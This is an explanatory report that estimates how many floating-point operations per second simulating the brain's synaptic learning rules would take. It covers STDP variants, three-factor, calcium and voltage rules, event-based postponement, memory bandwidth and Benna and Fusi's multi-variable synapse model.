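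Hardware designers have gone further and changed the curve. Xia and colleagues replace the exponential with powers of 2, which a chip can compute by shifting bits, and correct most of the resulting error by multiplying by 3/2. In their analysis, weights settle within 3.28% of where they would under the original rule. *NeuroCoreX* (2025) describes an emulator that drops the curve altogether. If two spikes fall within a set time window, the emulator raises the weight by a fixed amount for one order and lowers it by a fixed amount for the other. According to the paper, this behaves much like the exponential version as long as weights have more than 6 bits. The brain probably doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve either, since the measured effect of a pairing varies so much between synapses.

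### Rules that use more than pairs of spikes

The pair rule makes a wrong prediction about fast firing. Suppose the receiving neuron always fires 10 milliseconds after the sending neuron, and the pairing repeats 25 times a second. Each receiving spike then also comes 30 milliseconds before the next sending spike, which under the pair rule weakens the synapse and cancels some of the strengthening. Sjöström and Gerstner report that in experiments strengthening instead increases with frequency.

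The triplet rule, which Jean-Pascal Pfister and Wulfram Gerstner proposed in 2006, fixes this by making strengthening depend on one sending spike and two receiving spikes. It needs a second, slower trace y₂ in the receiving neuron. When that neuron fires, each incoming weight rises by A × x × y₂, where the program reads y₂ just before the new spike adds to it. A × y₂ is the same for all of the neuron's incoming synapses, so the program can calculate it once. Each synapse then needs a multiplication and an addition, or 2 FLOPs, instead of three operations. This is no more than the pair rule needs with a shared decay factor, so the triplet rule is considerably more realistic for almost no extra compute.

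Under voltage-based rules, a synapse can change even if the receiving neuron doesn't spike. Experimenters have produced lasting changes by pairing inputs with a steady rise in the receiving cell's voltage, and Sjöström and Gerstner suggest that voltage may be more fundamental than spike timing. In the rule that Claudia Clopath and colleagues developed, an arriving spike weakens the synapse if the receiving cell's voltage has recently been raised, which takes 1 to 2 FLOPs. The synapse strengthens for as long as the voltage is above a high threshold. A program simulating this rule can combine the voltage terms once per neuron, so strengthening takes 2 more FLOPs per synapse for each time-step above the threshold. With 1-millisecond steps, that is 2 to 4 FLOPs for a spike, which lasts a millisecond or two, and about 100 for a voltage rise that lasts 50 milliseconds.

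These counts assume that one voltage describes the whole cell. If dendritic branches have different voltages, the model has to compute each one, but that work belongs in the signalling term because signals within the cell also depend on those voltages.

### Rules that wait for a reward

Rewards often arrive seconds after the activity that led to them, when traces that last 10 milliseconds have disappeared. Three-factor rules deal with this by making the update depend on a third signal, often dopamine, as well as the activity of the sending and receiving neurons. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Adam Marblestone gives the example of a rule that strengthens a synapse if both neurons were active and there was dopamine in the last 3 seconds or so.

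In the usual version of dopamine-modulated STDP, the change that STDP would have made to the weight goes into an eligibility trace instead, a fading record at the synapse that lasts for seconds. If dopamine arrives in that time, the weight changes by the amount of dopamine multiplied by the trace. With a shared decay factor, updating the trace takes 2 FLOPs each time either neuron fires, and changing the weight takes 2 FLOPs for each burst of dopamine.

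The eligibility trace has to be at the synapse because it records a coincidence between two particular neurons. Eligibility traces therefore use far more memory than ordinary traces. *Synchrony-Gated Plasticity with Dopamine Modulation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) states that storage for ordinary traces grows with the number of neurons, while storage for eligibility traces grows with the number of connections. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, a program needs 2,000 ordinary traces but a million eligibility traces.

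Dopamine levels also vary continuously, and a program that changed every eligible weight each millisecond would use thousands of operations per synapse per second. If many synapses experience the same dopamine level, the program can instead keep one running total of dopamine for the group, discounted at the rate at which eligibility fades. It can then leave each weight out of date until a spike next affects the synapse, when it subtracts the previous running total from the current one, multiplies the difference by the eligibility trace, and adds the result to the weight. With the 2 FLOPs for the eligibility trace itself, that comes to 5 FLOPs per event.

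All this assumes that the condition for eligibility is as simple as STDP. Marblestone warns that setting the eligibility "flag" at a synapse might take a lot of fast computation, even if its effects come much later. He still expects three-factor rules to need no more than roughly 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse.

### Calcium-based rules

The common rules that need the most computation track the concentration of calcium inside the receiving side of the synapse, which many neuroscientists think controls the weight change. In a simplified model by Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel, a spike in either neuron adds some calcium, which then decays over tens of milliseconds. The weight falls while calcium is above a low threshold and rises while it is above a higher one. Spikes close together push calcium above the higher threshold, and with suitable settings the model produces the STDP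 curve without having it built in.

To update the weight, the program has to know how long calcium spent above each threshold since the last spike. Because the decay is exponential, the time above a threshold is the time constant multiplied by the logarithm of the starting concentration divided by the threshold. Here is a count for one update, in which a logarithm takes ten operations, like an exponential:

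- 2 FLOPs to decay the calcium value and add the new calcium, using a table for the decay
- 10 FLOPs for the logarithm of the calcium concentration
- 4 FLOPs for each of the two thresholds, to turn the logarithm into a time, multiply by a rate and add the result to the weight

The total is 20 FLOPs, plus a few comparisons. Using a second lookup table for the logarithm would reduce it to 10, and computing the decay without a table would raise it to a little over 30. These figures cover only weight changes proportional to the time calcium spends above each threshold. Fuller versions need more FLOPs because they make the change depend on the current weight or let the weight drift between spikes. The simplest program updates calcium and the weight at every synapse each millisecond, which takes only about 2 FLOPs per step but requires a thousand steps a second.

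### Comparing the counts

| Rule | FLOPs per synapse per update event | Kept at each synapse besides the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pair STDP with traces | 1–2 | Nothing |
| Pair STDP with an exponential at every synapse | About 13 | Nothing |
| Triplet STDP | 2 | Nothing |
| Voltage-based | 1–4, more if the voltage stays high | Nothing |
| Three-factor, occasional reward | 2 per spike and 2 per reward | Eligibility trace |
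| Three-factor, continuous dopamine | About 5 | Eligibility trace, last running total |
| Calcium-based | 10–30 | Calcium level, time of last update |

The counts exclude comparisons and the small amount of work done once per neuron. They also assume that the program acts only when an event occurs. The number of events per second is separate from these counts and affects the total at least as much.

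Carlsmith gives a figure of 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, with a question mark, for Hebbian rules, the family that includes STDP. The figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019). Eliasmith builds large simulated brains that perform tasks, and often uses a rule that multiplies the sending neuron's activity, the receiving neuron's activity and an error signal. He estimated that this takes three to five operations per synapse, to compute a couple of products and then change the weight.

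Eliasmith's rule is a three-factor rule without an eligibility trace, so its figure should be above the 1 to 2 FLOPs for pair STDP. Some of the difference also comes from how the program orders the multiplications. If the error signal is the same for all the synapses on a neuron, the program can multiply it by the receiving neuron's activity once, and each synapse then needs only 2 FLOPs. Eliasmith's figure has the advantage that its rule has trained working models, whereas an operation count for STDP shows only how much compute it takes to run STDP. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador September 12 2019* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives a similar answer without relying on a specific rule. He expects a small number of FLOPs per spike through a synapse to be enough for plasticity.

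A value from 3 to 5 seems sensible for an estimator who wants a single number. That range covers everything in the table except calcium-based rules, long periods of high voltage, and programs that compute an exponential unnecessarily.

### Whether STDP is the right rule to count

Bi and Poo's conditions were far from those in a living brain. The neurons came from embryos, and the dish was at room temperature. The fluid contained 3 millimolar calcium, about twice the concentration around neurons in the brain, which matters because STDP depends on calcium entering the cell. Sjöström and Gerstner still thought in 2010 that STDP was very likely to happen in the intact brain, at least where neurons fire at precise times in response to events. They cited several studies in living animals.

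In 2020, Yanis Inglebert and colleagues tested the effect of calcium concentration in slices of rat hippocampus. At 1.3 and 1.5 millimolar, pairs of single spikes produced no lasting change in either order. At 1.8 millimolar, they only weakened the synapse. Strengthening returned when the receiving neuron fired a burst of spikes or when the pairings were frequent enough. This is serious evidence against the pair rule as a description of the hippocampus, because the natural concentration is probably within this range.

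The result could raise or lower the count. A triplet rule, at 2 FLOPs, already makes strengthening depend on repeated firing, and a program could skip the strengthening step whenever the receiving neuron fires an isolated spike. Learning would then take fewer FLOPs than under the pair rule. But Inglebert and colleagues explained their results with a calcium-based model, and if no simpler rule can reproduce how the effects depend on timing, frequency and bursts together, the count rises to between 10 and 30 FLOPs.

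In other experiments, synapses changed in ways that a rule with a 20-millisecond window can't produce. In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues studied place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In mice running on a track, they found that a cell could acquire a new firing location in a single lap after a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage in its dendrites. Inputs active seconds before or after the plateau became stronger, including inputs that had not coincided with any spike in the receiving cell.

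The longer window does not increase the compute per update. The sending neuron's trace must last for seconds instead of milliseconds, but each neuron still needs only one trace, and each synapse still needs one multiplication and one addition. Aaron Milstein and colleagues later found that plateaus also weaken synapses that are already strong, which would raise the count to about 5 operations. Plateaus are much rarer than spikes. In 2025, Antoine Madar and colleagues compared models with recordings from mice in familiar and new environments, and found that this slow rule explained shifts in place cells' preferred locations better than STDP did. The events that triggered plasticity were rare, though more frequent in new environments. If most learning in the hippocampus works like this, counting it as STDP overstates the compute it needs.

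It is unclear how far this applies to the rest of the brain, and a single neuron may not have a single rule. William Wright and colleagues (2025) repeatedly imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. On the basal dendrites, which grow from the base of the cell body, the synapses that strengthened tended to be those that were active when the neuron spiked. On the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, strengthening depended instead on whether nearby synapses were active at the same time. Blocking the neurons from firing reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones.

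The basal synapses fit a rule like STDP, although imaging over days of learning can't confirm a 20-millisecond window. The apical synapses need a different rule, because their changes don't depend on the neuron's own firing. A program could keep a trace for each short stretch of dendrite, add to it with every arriving spike, and change a weight according to the local trace and the synapse's own recent activity. That would take about 3 or 4 FLOPs per arriving spike. If the influence of each neighbouring synapse depended on its exact distance, the program would need a multiplication and an addition for each neighbour, or about 20 FLOPs for ten neighbours, before it changed the weight.

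## How often plasticity has to be computed

A 2-FLOP update adds almost nothing to an estimate if each synapse needs one an hour, but makes up most of the estimate if each synapse needs one every millisecond. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Chris Eliasmith gives a figure of three to five operations per synapse but says the total depends on how often the updates happen.

Three rates are easy to confuse here:

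- how often the learning rule has to compute something at a synapse
- how often the synapse's weight changes by a noticeable amount
- how often the synapse stores a change that lasts for hours or longer

A FLOP/s estimate depends on how often the plasticity rule is computed, which can be far more often than the synaptic weight changes or a change is stored. Suppose a sending neuron and a receiving neuron each fire at random, about once a second. STDP then requires about two updates per second, one for each spike. In about 95% of these updates, the other neuron has not fired in the last 50 milliseconds, so its trace has almost vanished and the weight barely changes. Noticeable changes come about once every ten seconds, and many of them cancel out. Lasting changes are probably much rarer, since Bi and Poo needed 60 well-timed pairings to strengthen their synapses by 48%.

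### Why slow changes should be cheap

Carlsmith argues that changes that happen much less often than spikes should add little compute, even if modelling each one takes a lot of arithmetic. The growth of new neurons is an extreme example. Adult humans seem to gain hundreds a day at most. Even at 1,000 a day, with each new neuron forming 10,000 synapses, the brain would gain only about 100 synapses per second, while its existing synapses received 1e14 spikes per second.

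Existing neurons also gain and lose synapses. In 2005, Yi Zuo and colleagues found that adult mice lost 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines over two weeks and grew a similar share. If human synapses turn over at the same rate, a brain with 1e14 of them loses 2 to 4 million per second and gains about as many. At 1,000 FLOPs per gain or loss, this turnover takes less than 1e10 FLOP/s, or one ten-thousandth of the reference case. Each gain or loss would have to take more than 10 million FLOPs for turnover to match the compute for signalling.

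The true rate is probably higher, because comparing images taken two weeks apart misses any spine that appears and vanishes in between. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. But even if the brain replaced 5% of its synapses every half-hour, the total at 1,000 FLOPs per event would be about 6e12 FLOP/s, or 6% of the reference case.

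Carlsmith expects something similar for many long-term changes in weights. Some require the cell to build new receptors or ion channels, which probably takes a lot more resources than passing on a spike. Others need unusual activity to trigger them. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo, who first reported long-lasting strengthening in 1973, produced it with bursts of stimulation several seconds long. Memory also needs some stability, since a synapse that overwrote its weight every few seconds could not store anything for years.

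Suppose every synapse stores one lasting change per hour and each change takes 1,000 FLOPs, far more than any common plasticity rule needs for one update. Learning would then take about 3e13 FLOP/s, for a learning factor of 1.3. If learning required no other computation, most estimators could ignore it.

### The reply about hidden variables

However, a model may need a lot of computation to determine whether a change is due. A smoke alarm may go off once in ten years, but it has to test the air constantly. Carlsmith raises the same objection, noting that the variables that determine a change may need updating much more often than the change occurs.

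In Open Philanthropy's notes, Adam Marblestone agrees that if synapses adjust their weights slowly, the adjustments need little compute per millisecond, however complex the learning. He thinks operations at each spike, such as setting the "flag" in a three-factor rule, are more likely to require more compute.

Slow processes could also need a lot of compute in total if there are enough of them. Marblestone mentions neuropeptides, signalling molecules that spread slowly between cells but come in very many kinds in the cortex. Carlsmith's endnotes cite Upinder Bhalla's 2014 estimate of about 1e6 "computations per second" per neuron for the chemical activity inside neurons. At one FLOP each, that would be 1e17 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, a thousand times the reference case. But a model may not have to reproduce every chemical event, and many of these events may only keep the cell running.

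The objection does rule out using the storage rate, but a variable that changes quickly doesn't always need frequent computation. A trace decays continuously, for example, but its decay between spikes is completely predictable, so a program can calculate its current value only when a spike makes that value relevant. How often a variable has to be computed depends on how often something unpredictable happens to it, which for most of the rules in use is when a spike or a reward arrives.

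### Totals for the reference case

If every neuron in the reference case fires once a second, there are 2e14 STDP updates per second, two for each spike through a synapse. At 2 FLOPs each, learning takes 4e14 FLOP/s, four times as much as signalling.

Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not anything has happened there, takes far more:

| What the model computes | Events per second | FLOPs per event | FLOP/s for learning | Learning factor |
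|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and loss of synapses | 5e6 to 8e6 | 1,000 | Less than 1e10 | 1.0001 |
| One stored change per synapse per hour | 3e10 | 1,000 | 3e13 | 1.3 |
| STDP at the spikes of both neurons | 2e14 | 2 | 4e14 | 5 |
| Every synapse each millisecond | 1e17 | 2 | 2e17 | 2,001 |

The factor of 5 for STDP doesn't depend on the firing rate, as long as both neurons have the same average rate. At 0.1 spikes per second, the compute for signalling and the compute for STDP both fall to a tenth. The compute for millisecond updates stays at 2e17, so the learning factor for those updates would rise to about 20,000.

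Carlsmith considers computing plasticity at every time-step the most salient route to a high estimate for learning. Each FLOP per synapse per millisecond adds 1e17 FLOP/s with 1e14 synapses, or 1e18 with 1e15. In the reference case, 2 FLOPs per millisecond amounts to 2,000 FLOPs for every spike through a synapse. Marblestone says it would be very strange if a synapse needed thousands of FLOPs per spike, partly because it contains a limited number of mechanisms and each of them is noisy. This is a judgement about biology, but it fits the arithmetic, since nearly all of the 2,000 FLOPs would go into tracking a predictable decay.

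The compute for STDP could also be lower than 4e14 FLOP/s. Because about 95% of the updates are close to zero when neurons fire independently once a second, a program could keep a list of the neurons that have fired in the last 50 milliseconds and change only the weights between pairs that were both active. That would leave about 1e13 updates per second, or 2e13 FLOP/s, plus the comparisons and memory accesses needed to maintain the list. The reduction would be smaller in a real brain, where connected neurons tend to fire together. It would almost disappear for rules with windows of several seconds, because a neuron that fires once a second has almost always fired within the window.

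### Postponing the work until a synapse is next used

A program can avoid updating each trace every millisecond by storing the trace's value and the time of its last update. At the next spike, it applies all the decay since that update in one step.

This works even for rules with several layers of hidden variables. *Reducing the computational footprint for real-time BCPNN learning* (Vogginger, Schüffny and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a rule that uses Bayesian statistics to set weights. The rule has eight variables at three speeds. Fast traces follow the spikes over 5 to 100 milliseconds, slower ones follow the fast traces, and the slowest can average over several minutes. The weight depends on the slowest variables. The rule is a good test of the objection about hidden variables because its slow effects depend on signals that last only milliseconds.

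Modellers usually ran this rule by updating every variable at every time-step. Vogginger and colleagues solved the equations so that a program could update the variables only when a spike occurred. They then rewrote the solution so that the variables decay independently between spikes, which cut the additions and multiplications for the synapse's own traces from 19 to 7 per update. They compared the methods on a million synapses, with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs all firing at random.

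At one spike per second, the event-based program was about 8 times as fast as the time-stepped program, which used 1-millisecond steps, and 16 times as fast when it used lookup tables for the exponentials. At very low firing rates, event-based methods were up to 100 times as fast. The advantage shrank as firing increased, and at 100 spikes per second the time-stepped program was slightly faster than even the event-based version with lookup tables.

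Replacing 1,000 steps per second with two events cut the number of updates by a factor of 500, but the benchmark ran only 16 times faster. Each event takes more arithmetic than a time-step, and some of the benchmark's other calculations still ran every millisecond. The FLOP/s totals in the table therefore don't predict run time. Still, the result is strong evidence that a model with fast hidden variables doesn't have to update every synapse each millisecond.

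STDP programs can also postpone weight changes caused by the receiving neuron until a spike arrives from the sending neuron, because the weight affects signalling only then. NEST, a widely used simulator, does this by keeping a short record of when each neuron fired. When a spike arrives at a synapse, NEST reads the receiving neuron's record and makes all the overdue changes before using the weight.

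Suppose a weight starts at 0.5, the largest change in either direction is 0.01, and the traces decay with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The sending neuron fires at 0 and 1,000 milliseconds, and the receiving neuron fires at 10 and 990. An ordinary program raises the weight by 0.0037 at 10 milliseconds, makes a negligible change at 990, and lowers the weight by 0.0037 at 1,000. A program that postpones the work makes all three changes at 1,000 milliseconds, in the same order, and ends with the same weight. Its stored weight is out of date between 10 and 1,000 milliseconds, but the weight isn't used during that time because the sending neuron doesn't fire.

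Postponing weight changes this way mainly saves memory accesses. It saves little arithmetic compared with ordinary event-based STDP, because the program still has to compute each change. In the reference case, the program accesses each synapse once a second instead of twice, and it can do so when it has to read the weight for signalling anyway.

### Rules that need a continuous signal

Weight updates are harder to postpone when the weight depends on something that varies between spikes. Under the voltage-based rule of Claudia Clopath and colleagues, for example, a program that stored only spike times would have no record of how long the voltage had stayed high since the last spike.

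In 2021, Jonas Stapmanns and colleagues found a way around this by having each neuron keep a record of its voltage. All the synapses on the neuron share the record, and each one uses it to compute the updates it missed when its next spike arrives. They tested the method in NEST on the Clopath rule and on Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn's rule, which is also voltage-based. For both rules, the event-based programs clearly outperformed one that updated the synapses at every time-step. The amount of voltage history a program has to store differs a lot between the rules, and compressing or sampling it could make the program much faster.

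The shared record matters because each neuron has about a thousand synapses. Recording one voltage per neuron every millisecond means storing 1e14 values per second across the brain, while recording a separate voltage for every synapse would mean storing 1e17. A rule that depended on the continuous voltage at each spine could therefore bring back the compute that postponement was supposed to avoid. So could a rule in which the weight drifts between spikes according to an equation with no exact solution, unless a lookup table gave a good enough answer.

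It is unclear whether the brain needs such rules. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits in crabs, told Carlsmith that slow and fast processes interact, and that the usual separation between them comes partly from the limits of experiments and computers. If a slow process responds to every small change in a fast one, its computation would be harder to postpone. But it could justify 2e17 FLOP/s only if it responded separately at each synapse in a way that affects performance.

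### What simulators measured with plasticity on and off

Friedemann Zenke and Wulfram Gerstner timed networks with and without plasticity in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* (2014). One test used 10,000 neurons firing at around 43 spikes per second, connected by about 10 million synapses. On a single processor core, turning on STDP multiplied the run time by about 2.5 in Auryn, a simulator that Zenke wrote for studying plasticity, and by about 3.5 in NEST.

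These are direct measurements of a learning factor, though in run time instead of FLOPs. They are lower than the 5 calculated for STDP, but that calculation covers only synapses, while the simulators also had to update the neurons every tenth of a millisecond and applied STDP only to connections between excitatory neurons. The measured factors would probably be even lower at one spike per second, because the work at synapses would shrink to about a fortieth while the regular work on neurons stayed the same.

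In this test, plasticity added about three times as much running time in NEST, which postpones weight updates, as in Auryn, which changes weights immediately whenever either neuron fires. Zenke and Gerstner attribute part of the overhead in NEST's method to storing old spike times and calculating exponentials when it applies the postponed updates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of postponement, because NEST was also about half as fast as Auryn with plasticity switched off.

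Auryn also updates the traces of sending neurons at every time-step, even though it could wait for a spike. Waiting would take fewer FLOPs, but the constant updates were faster overall because modern processors can apply one simple instruction to many numbers at once.

Postponing updates has worked better on graphics processors. In 2021, Dennis Bautembach and colleagues combined it with event-based updates and made STDP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in the nearest competing simulator. Graphics processors can do a lot of arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, so it makes sense for a program to do more work each time it accesses a synapse.

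### Why memory traffic can cost more than arithmetic

To change a weight, a computer has to fetch it from memory, do the arithmetic and write the result back. For a learning rule that needs only one or two operations, fetching and writing can easily take longer than the arithmetic.

Suppose each weight in the reference case takes 4 bytes. With fixed weights, the program reads 4 bytes for each spike through a synapse, or 4e14 bytes per second. Immediate STDP also writes the changed weight back, then reads and writes it again when the receiving neuron fires, for a total of 1.6e15 bytes per second. Postponing the updates removes the second read and write and lowers the total to 8e14 bytes per second. Plasticity therefore multiplies the memory traffic for weights by 4 with immediate updates and by 2 with postponed ones.

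A V100 graphics chip can move about 9e11 bytes per second to and from its main memory. Immediate STDP would need the memory bandwidth of about 1,800 of these chips, although five could do the arithmetic for signalling and learning together. If synapses were updated every millisecond, the arithmetic would take about 2,000 chips and the memory traffic nearly 900,000.

These figures assume that memory runs at full speed, which is unlikely because the weights are scattered. A program usually stores the weights of a neuron's outgoing connections together, so that it can find them when the neuron fires. The weights of the neuron's incoming connections, which STDP also uses, are then spread throughout memory. A second index of incoming connections solves the problem but uses more memory.

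*Memory-Efficient Synaptic Connectivity for Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Pedroni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of STDP that postpones updates and needs only the outgoing lists. In a test with 256 sending and 256 receiving neurons, it produced exactly the same spikes and weights as ordinary STDP. Intel's Loihi chip and the SpiNNaker computer, two well-known systems for running spiking networks, also delay updates. According to Pedroni and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind only approximated STDP or relied on a particular balance of firing rates in the network.

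Plasticity also takes up storage. One large cortical simulator uses 12 bytes for a fixed synapse and 20 for a plastic one. For 1e14 synapses, making them all plastic would raise the total from 1.2 million to 2 million gigabytes. Vogginger and colleagues found that using 22 bits per variable was at least as accurate as the usual program with 1-millisecond steps, which would save nearly a third of the storage needed for standard 32-bit numbers.

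Either memory or computation can limit a simulation's speed. Zenke and Gerstner suspected that memory limited their larger runs, but they didn't test this directly. Earlier supercomputer runs of the rule that Vogginger and colleagues studied were limited by computation, which makes sense because the rule requires so much arithmetic at each synapse. For simple STDP, a measured slowdown probably reflects memory more than FLOPs, so an estimator shouldn't convert it directly into extra FLOP/s.

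### Whether the largest simulations include learning

Measurements from a simulation near the size of the human brain would be more useful than tests on 10,000 neurons, but the largest recent simulations left out plasticity. In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues described a model with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 graphics chips. They adjusted its parameters to match brain scans, but its synapses did not learn from the spikes passing through them. A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, also had no long-term plasticity.

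Vogginger and colleagues cite earlier supercomputer simulations with 29 million spiking units and 295 billion plastic connections, although each unit stands for a small group of neurons. Simulation length is a greater difficulty than size, because learning can take a long time to have much effect. A few seconds of activity can be enough to study signalling, while experiments on memory often follow the tissue for a day or more. Zenke and Gerstner found it hard to run even networks of several thousand neurons at more than ten times real time on ordinary computers, so simulating one day of learning took at least a few hours.

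## Synapses that store more than one number

The learning rules counted so far mostly treat the weight as the only long-lasting variable in a synapse. Some theorists think a single weight can't be enough, because each new memory would partly erase the old ones. They propose that a synapse also has hidden variables, which change more slowly than the weight and pull it back towards its earlier values. A program would have to compute those variables too, so an update could take far more than the 1 to 2 FLOPs of pair STDP.

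### How new memories overwrite old ones

Network models from the 1980s seemed to show that the number of memories a network can hold grows in proportion to its size. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, trace this result to the simplifying assumption that a synapse could grow stronger without limit.

Suppose instead that every synapse is either weak or strong, and that each memory is a random pattern of weak and strong synapses. When a memory arrives, a random half of the synapses take the values in its pattern and the rest don't change. Each newer memory overwrites a random half in the same way, which halves the trace of the first. The first memory is lost once its trace is no stronger than the chance match between a random pattern and the synapses, which is about 1/√N for N synapses. That takes about 6 newer memories with 10,000 synapses and about 22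 with 1e14.

Synapses that change less readily keep memories for longer, but each memory starts out fainter. If a new memory changed only one in a million of the 1e14 synapses, it would last until about 2 million newer memories had been stored. But its trace would start at only 10 times the chance level, compared with 5 million times in the first example.

Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a way around this trade-off in 2005. In their cascade model, a synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of levels. Repeated changes in one direction move the synapse to deeper levels, where an opposing change is less likely to flip it. Synapses at shallow levels pick up new memories easily, while those at deep levels keep old ones. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) reports that the cascade model works significantly better than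 mixing fast and slow synapses, although memory lifetime grows with the number of synapses in roughly the same way in both.

Benna and Fusi improved on the cascade with a chain of interacting variables in each synapse:

| Synapse | Memory lifetime grows as | Increase from 1e4 to 1e14 synapses | Initial strength grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, easily changed | log N | About 4 times | √N |
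| Two strengths, rarely changed | √N | 100,000 times | Hardly at all |
| Cascade model | √N | 100,000 times | About √N |
| Benna and Fusi's chain | N / log N | About 3 billion times | Slightly slower than √N |

For a brain with 1e14 synapses, Benna and Fusi calculate that the chain could increase memory capacity by a factor of almost 1e7 over earlier models. This assumes an ideal observer who can read all the synapses relevant to a memory. For a single neuron with perhaps 10,000 synapses, the increase would be only about tenfold, from √N = 100 to N / log N ≈ 1,100, ignoring constant factors.

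Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is at realistic sizes. Lahiri and Ganguli, in *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, argue on theoretical grounds alone that synapses must have many internal states. But Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that with a realistic number of synapses per neuron, synapses with a few fixed strengths can store about as much as synapses with unlimited, continuous weights. The brain may also protect memories in other ways, such as moving them between regions or replaying them during sleep. Replay consists of spikes, which the signalling estimate already includes.

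### A chain of slower and slower variables

In Benna and Fusi's model, each synapse has a row of numbers, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The first is the weight, which a rule such as STDP changes. Each number then drifts towards its neighbours, and the numbers further along the row drift more slowly.

Benna and Fusi compare this to a row of beakers with tubes between them. Strengthening the synapse pours liquid into the first beaker, weakening it takes liquid out, and the levels then gradually even out. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before it, and each tube is half as wide. In one time-step, the flow through a tube is:

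flow from beaker k to beaker k+1 = gₖ × (uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

Here gₖ is the tube's width, 1/8 for the first tube, 1/16 for the second, and so on. The beakers have sizes 1, 2, 4, and so on, and each beaker's level changes by its net flow divided by its size.

Suppose all the levels start at 0 and a memory raises the weight by 1. In the first time-step, 0.125 units flow into the second beaker. The weight falls to 0.875, and the second level rises to only 0.0625 because that beaker is twice as large. After another step, the first three levels are about 0.773, 0.111 and 0.001. If a later memory then lowers the weight by 1, it drops to −0.227, below the level in the second beaker, so liquid flows back and partly reverses the change. Repeated strengthening fills the deeper beakers, which makes the weight harder to lower permanently.

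With these settings, the strength of a memory's trace is proportional to 1/√t, where t is the memory's age, so a memory 100 times as old has a trace one-tenth as strong. A slower power-law decay would let changes pile up in the weight without limit.

A short chain is enough, because each extra variable quadruples the longest time the chain can hold a trace. Benna and Fusi's formula gives about 34 million time-steps for 12 variables, or 64 years at one memory a minute. STDP in the reference case changes each weight twice a second, and even at that rate 16 variables would cover a human lifetime.

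The model reproduces some known features of memory, including the advantage of spacing out practice. This is encouraging, but it doesn't identify which molecules would act as the beakers. The model's memory also gets drastically worse unless strengthening and weakening stay closely balanced. Benna and Fusi suggest that the brain actively maintains this balance. That would take some extra computation, though probably not much if the adjustments are slow.

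### Counting the operations in the chain

For each tube, a program has to:

- subtract one level from the other (1 FLOP)
- multiply the difference by a constant and subtract the result from the first level (2 FLOPs)
- multiply the difference by another constant and add the result to the second level (2 FLOPs)

The last beaker also has a small leak, which takes 2 FLOPs to compute. A chain of 12 variables therefore takes 57 FLOPs per step, and a chain of 30 takes 147.

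Much of this arithmetic has little effect because the slow variables barely change at each step. The levels on either side of each tube even out about a quarter as fast as those at the previous tube, so the program could do the arithmetic for the first tube at every step, the second at every fourth step, the third at every sixteenth, and so on. The average would then be 5 + 1.25 + 0.31 + ..., or about 7 FLOPs per step, however long the chain is.

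If liquid also flows between spikes, the program can postpone calculating that flow too. The equations are linear, so a change of variables turns the chain into a set of numbers that each decay independently. With a table of decay factors, updating them at the next spike takes about 3 FLOPs per variable, or 36 for a chain of 12. This shortcut fails if a level reaches a limit, but Benna and Fusi found that levels rarely do.

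### A test on learning without forgetting

Artificial neural networks have a similar problem, called catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on a new task can wipe out its ability to do an old one. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested whether Benna and Fusi's chain would help.

Their first test used a simple program without a neural network. It learned to find a reward in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid, and the researchers moved the reward to the opposite corner every 10,000 attempts. With a chain of three variables behind each learned value, the program adjusted to later moves of the reward much faster than the ordinary version.

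They then trained neural networks on two small video games. In Cart-Pole, the player keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and in Catcher, the player catches falling fruit. Each network played 20,000 rounds of one game before switching to the other. The ordinary networks learned Cart-Pole at first, but after training on Catcher, relearning it was very hard or impossible. Networks with the chain relearned it quickly every time. They were sometimes slower to learn Catcher early on, but later relearned it faster than any of the ordinary networks.

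The chain also helped with a single game, Cart-Pole. Programs that learn games this way usually store past experiences and keep retraining on them. Without that store, none of the ordinary networks became consistently good at Cart-Pole, while those with the chain learned to play perfectly in most runs. In Catcher, the ordinary network did fine and learned slightly faster than the one with the chain.

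These results show that the extra variables can improve performance on a task, which has been shown for few complex models of synapses. But the games are very simple, and most comparisons used only three runs of each network. In early tests on larger networks playing Atari games, the chain made it harder to match the scores of ordinary networks, and Kaplanis and colleagues did not know why. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) still counts models like Benna and Fusi's as promising candidates for continual learning.

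### Why the run time says little about FLOPs

Each weight in the game-playing networks had a chain of 30 variables, including the weight itself, yet the networks took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as ordinary ones. Carlsmith estimates that a model with synapses like these needs roughly 2 to 30 times the FLOPs of a model with one number per synapse, but says the range is very uncertain. The factor of 2 matches the run time. The factor of 30 seems to come from the number of variables, since Kaplanis and colleagues note that the computation grows in proportion to it.

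The low run time depended on advancing the chain by one long step after each batch of 64 training examples, instead of by 64 short ones. By the count above, this cuts the chain's arithmetic from 147 FLOPs per weight per example to about 2. The long step worked because Kaplanis and colleagues had made the first tube very narrow. With the width in Benna and Fusi's original example, it would have made the levels swing wildly.

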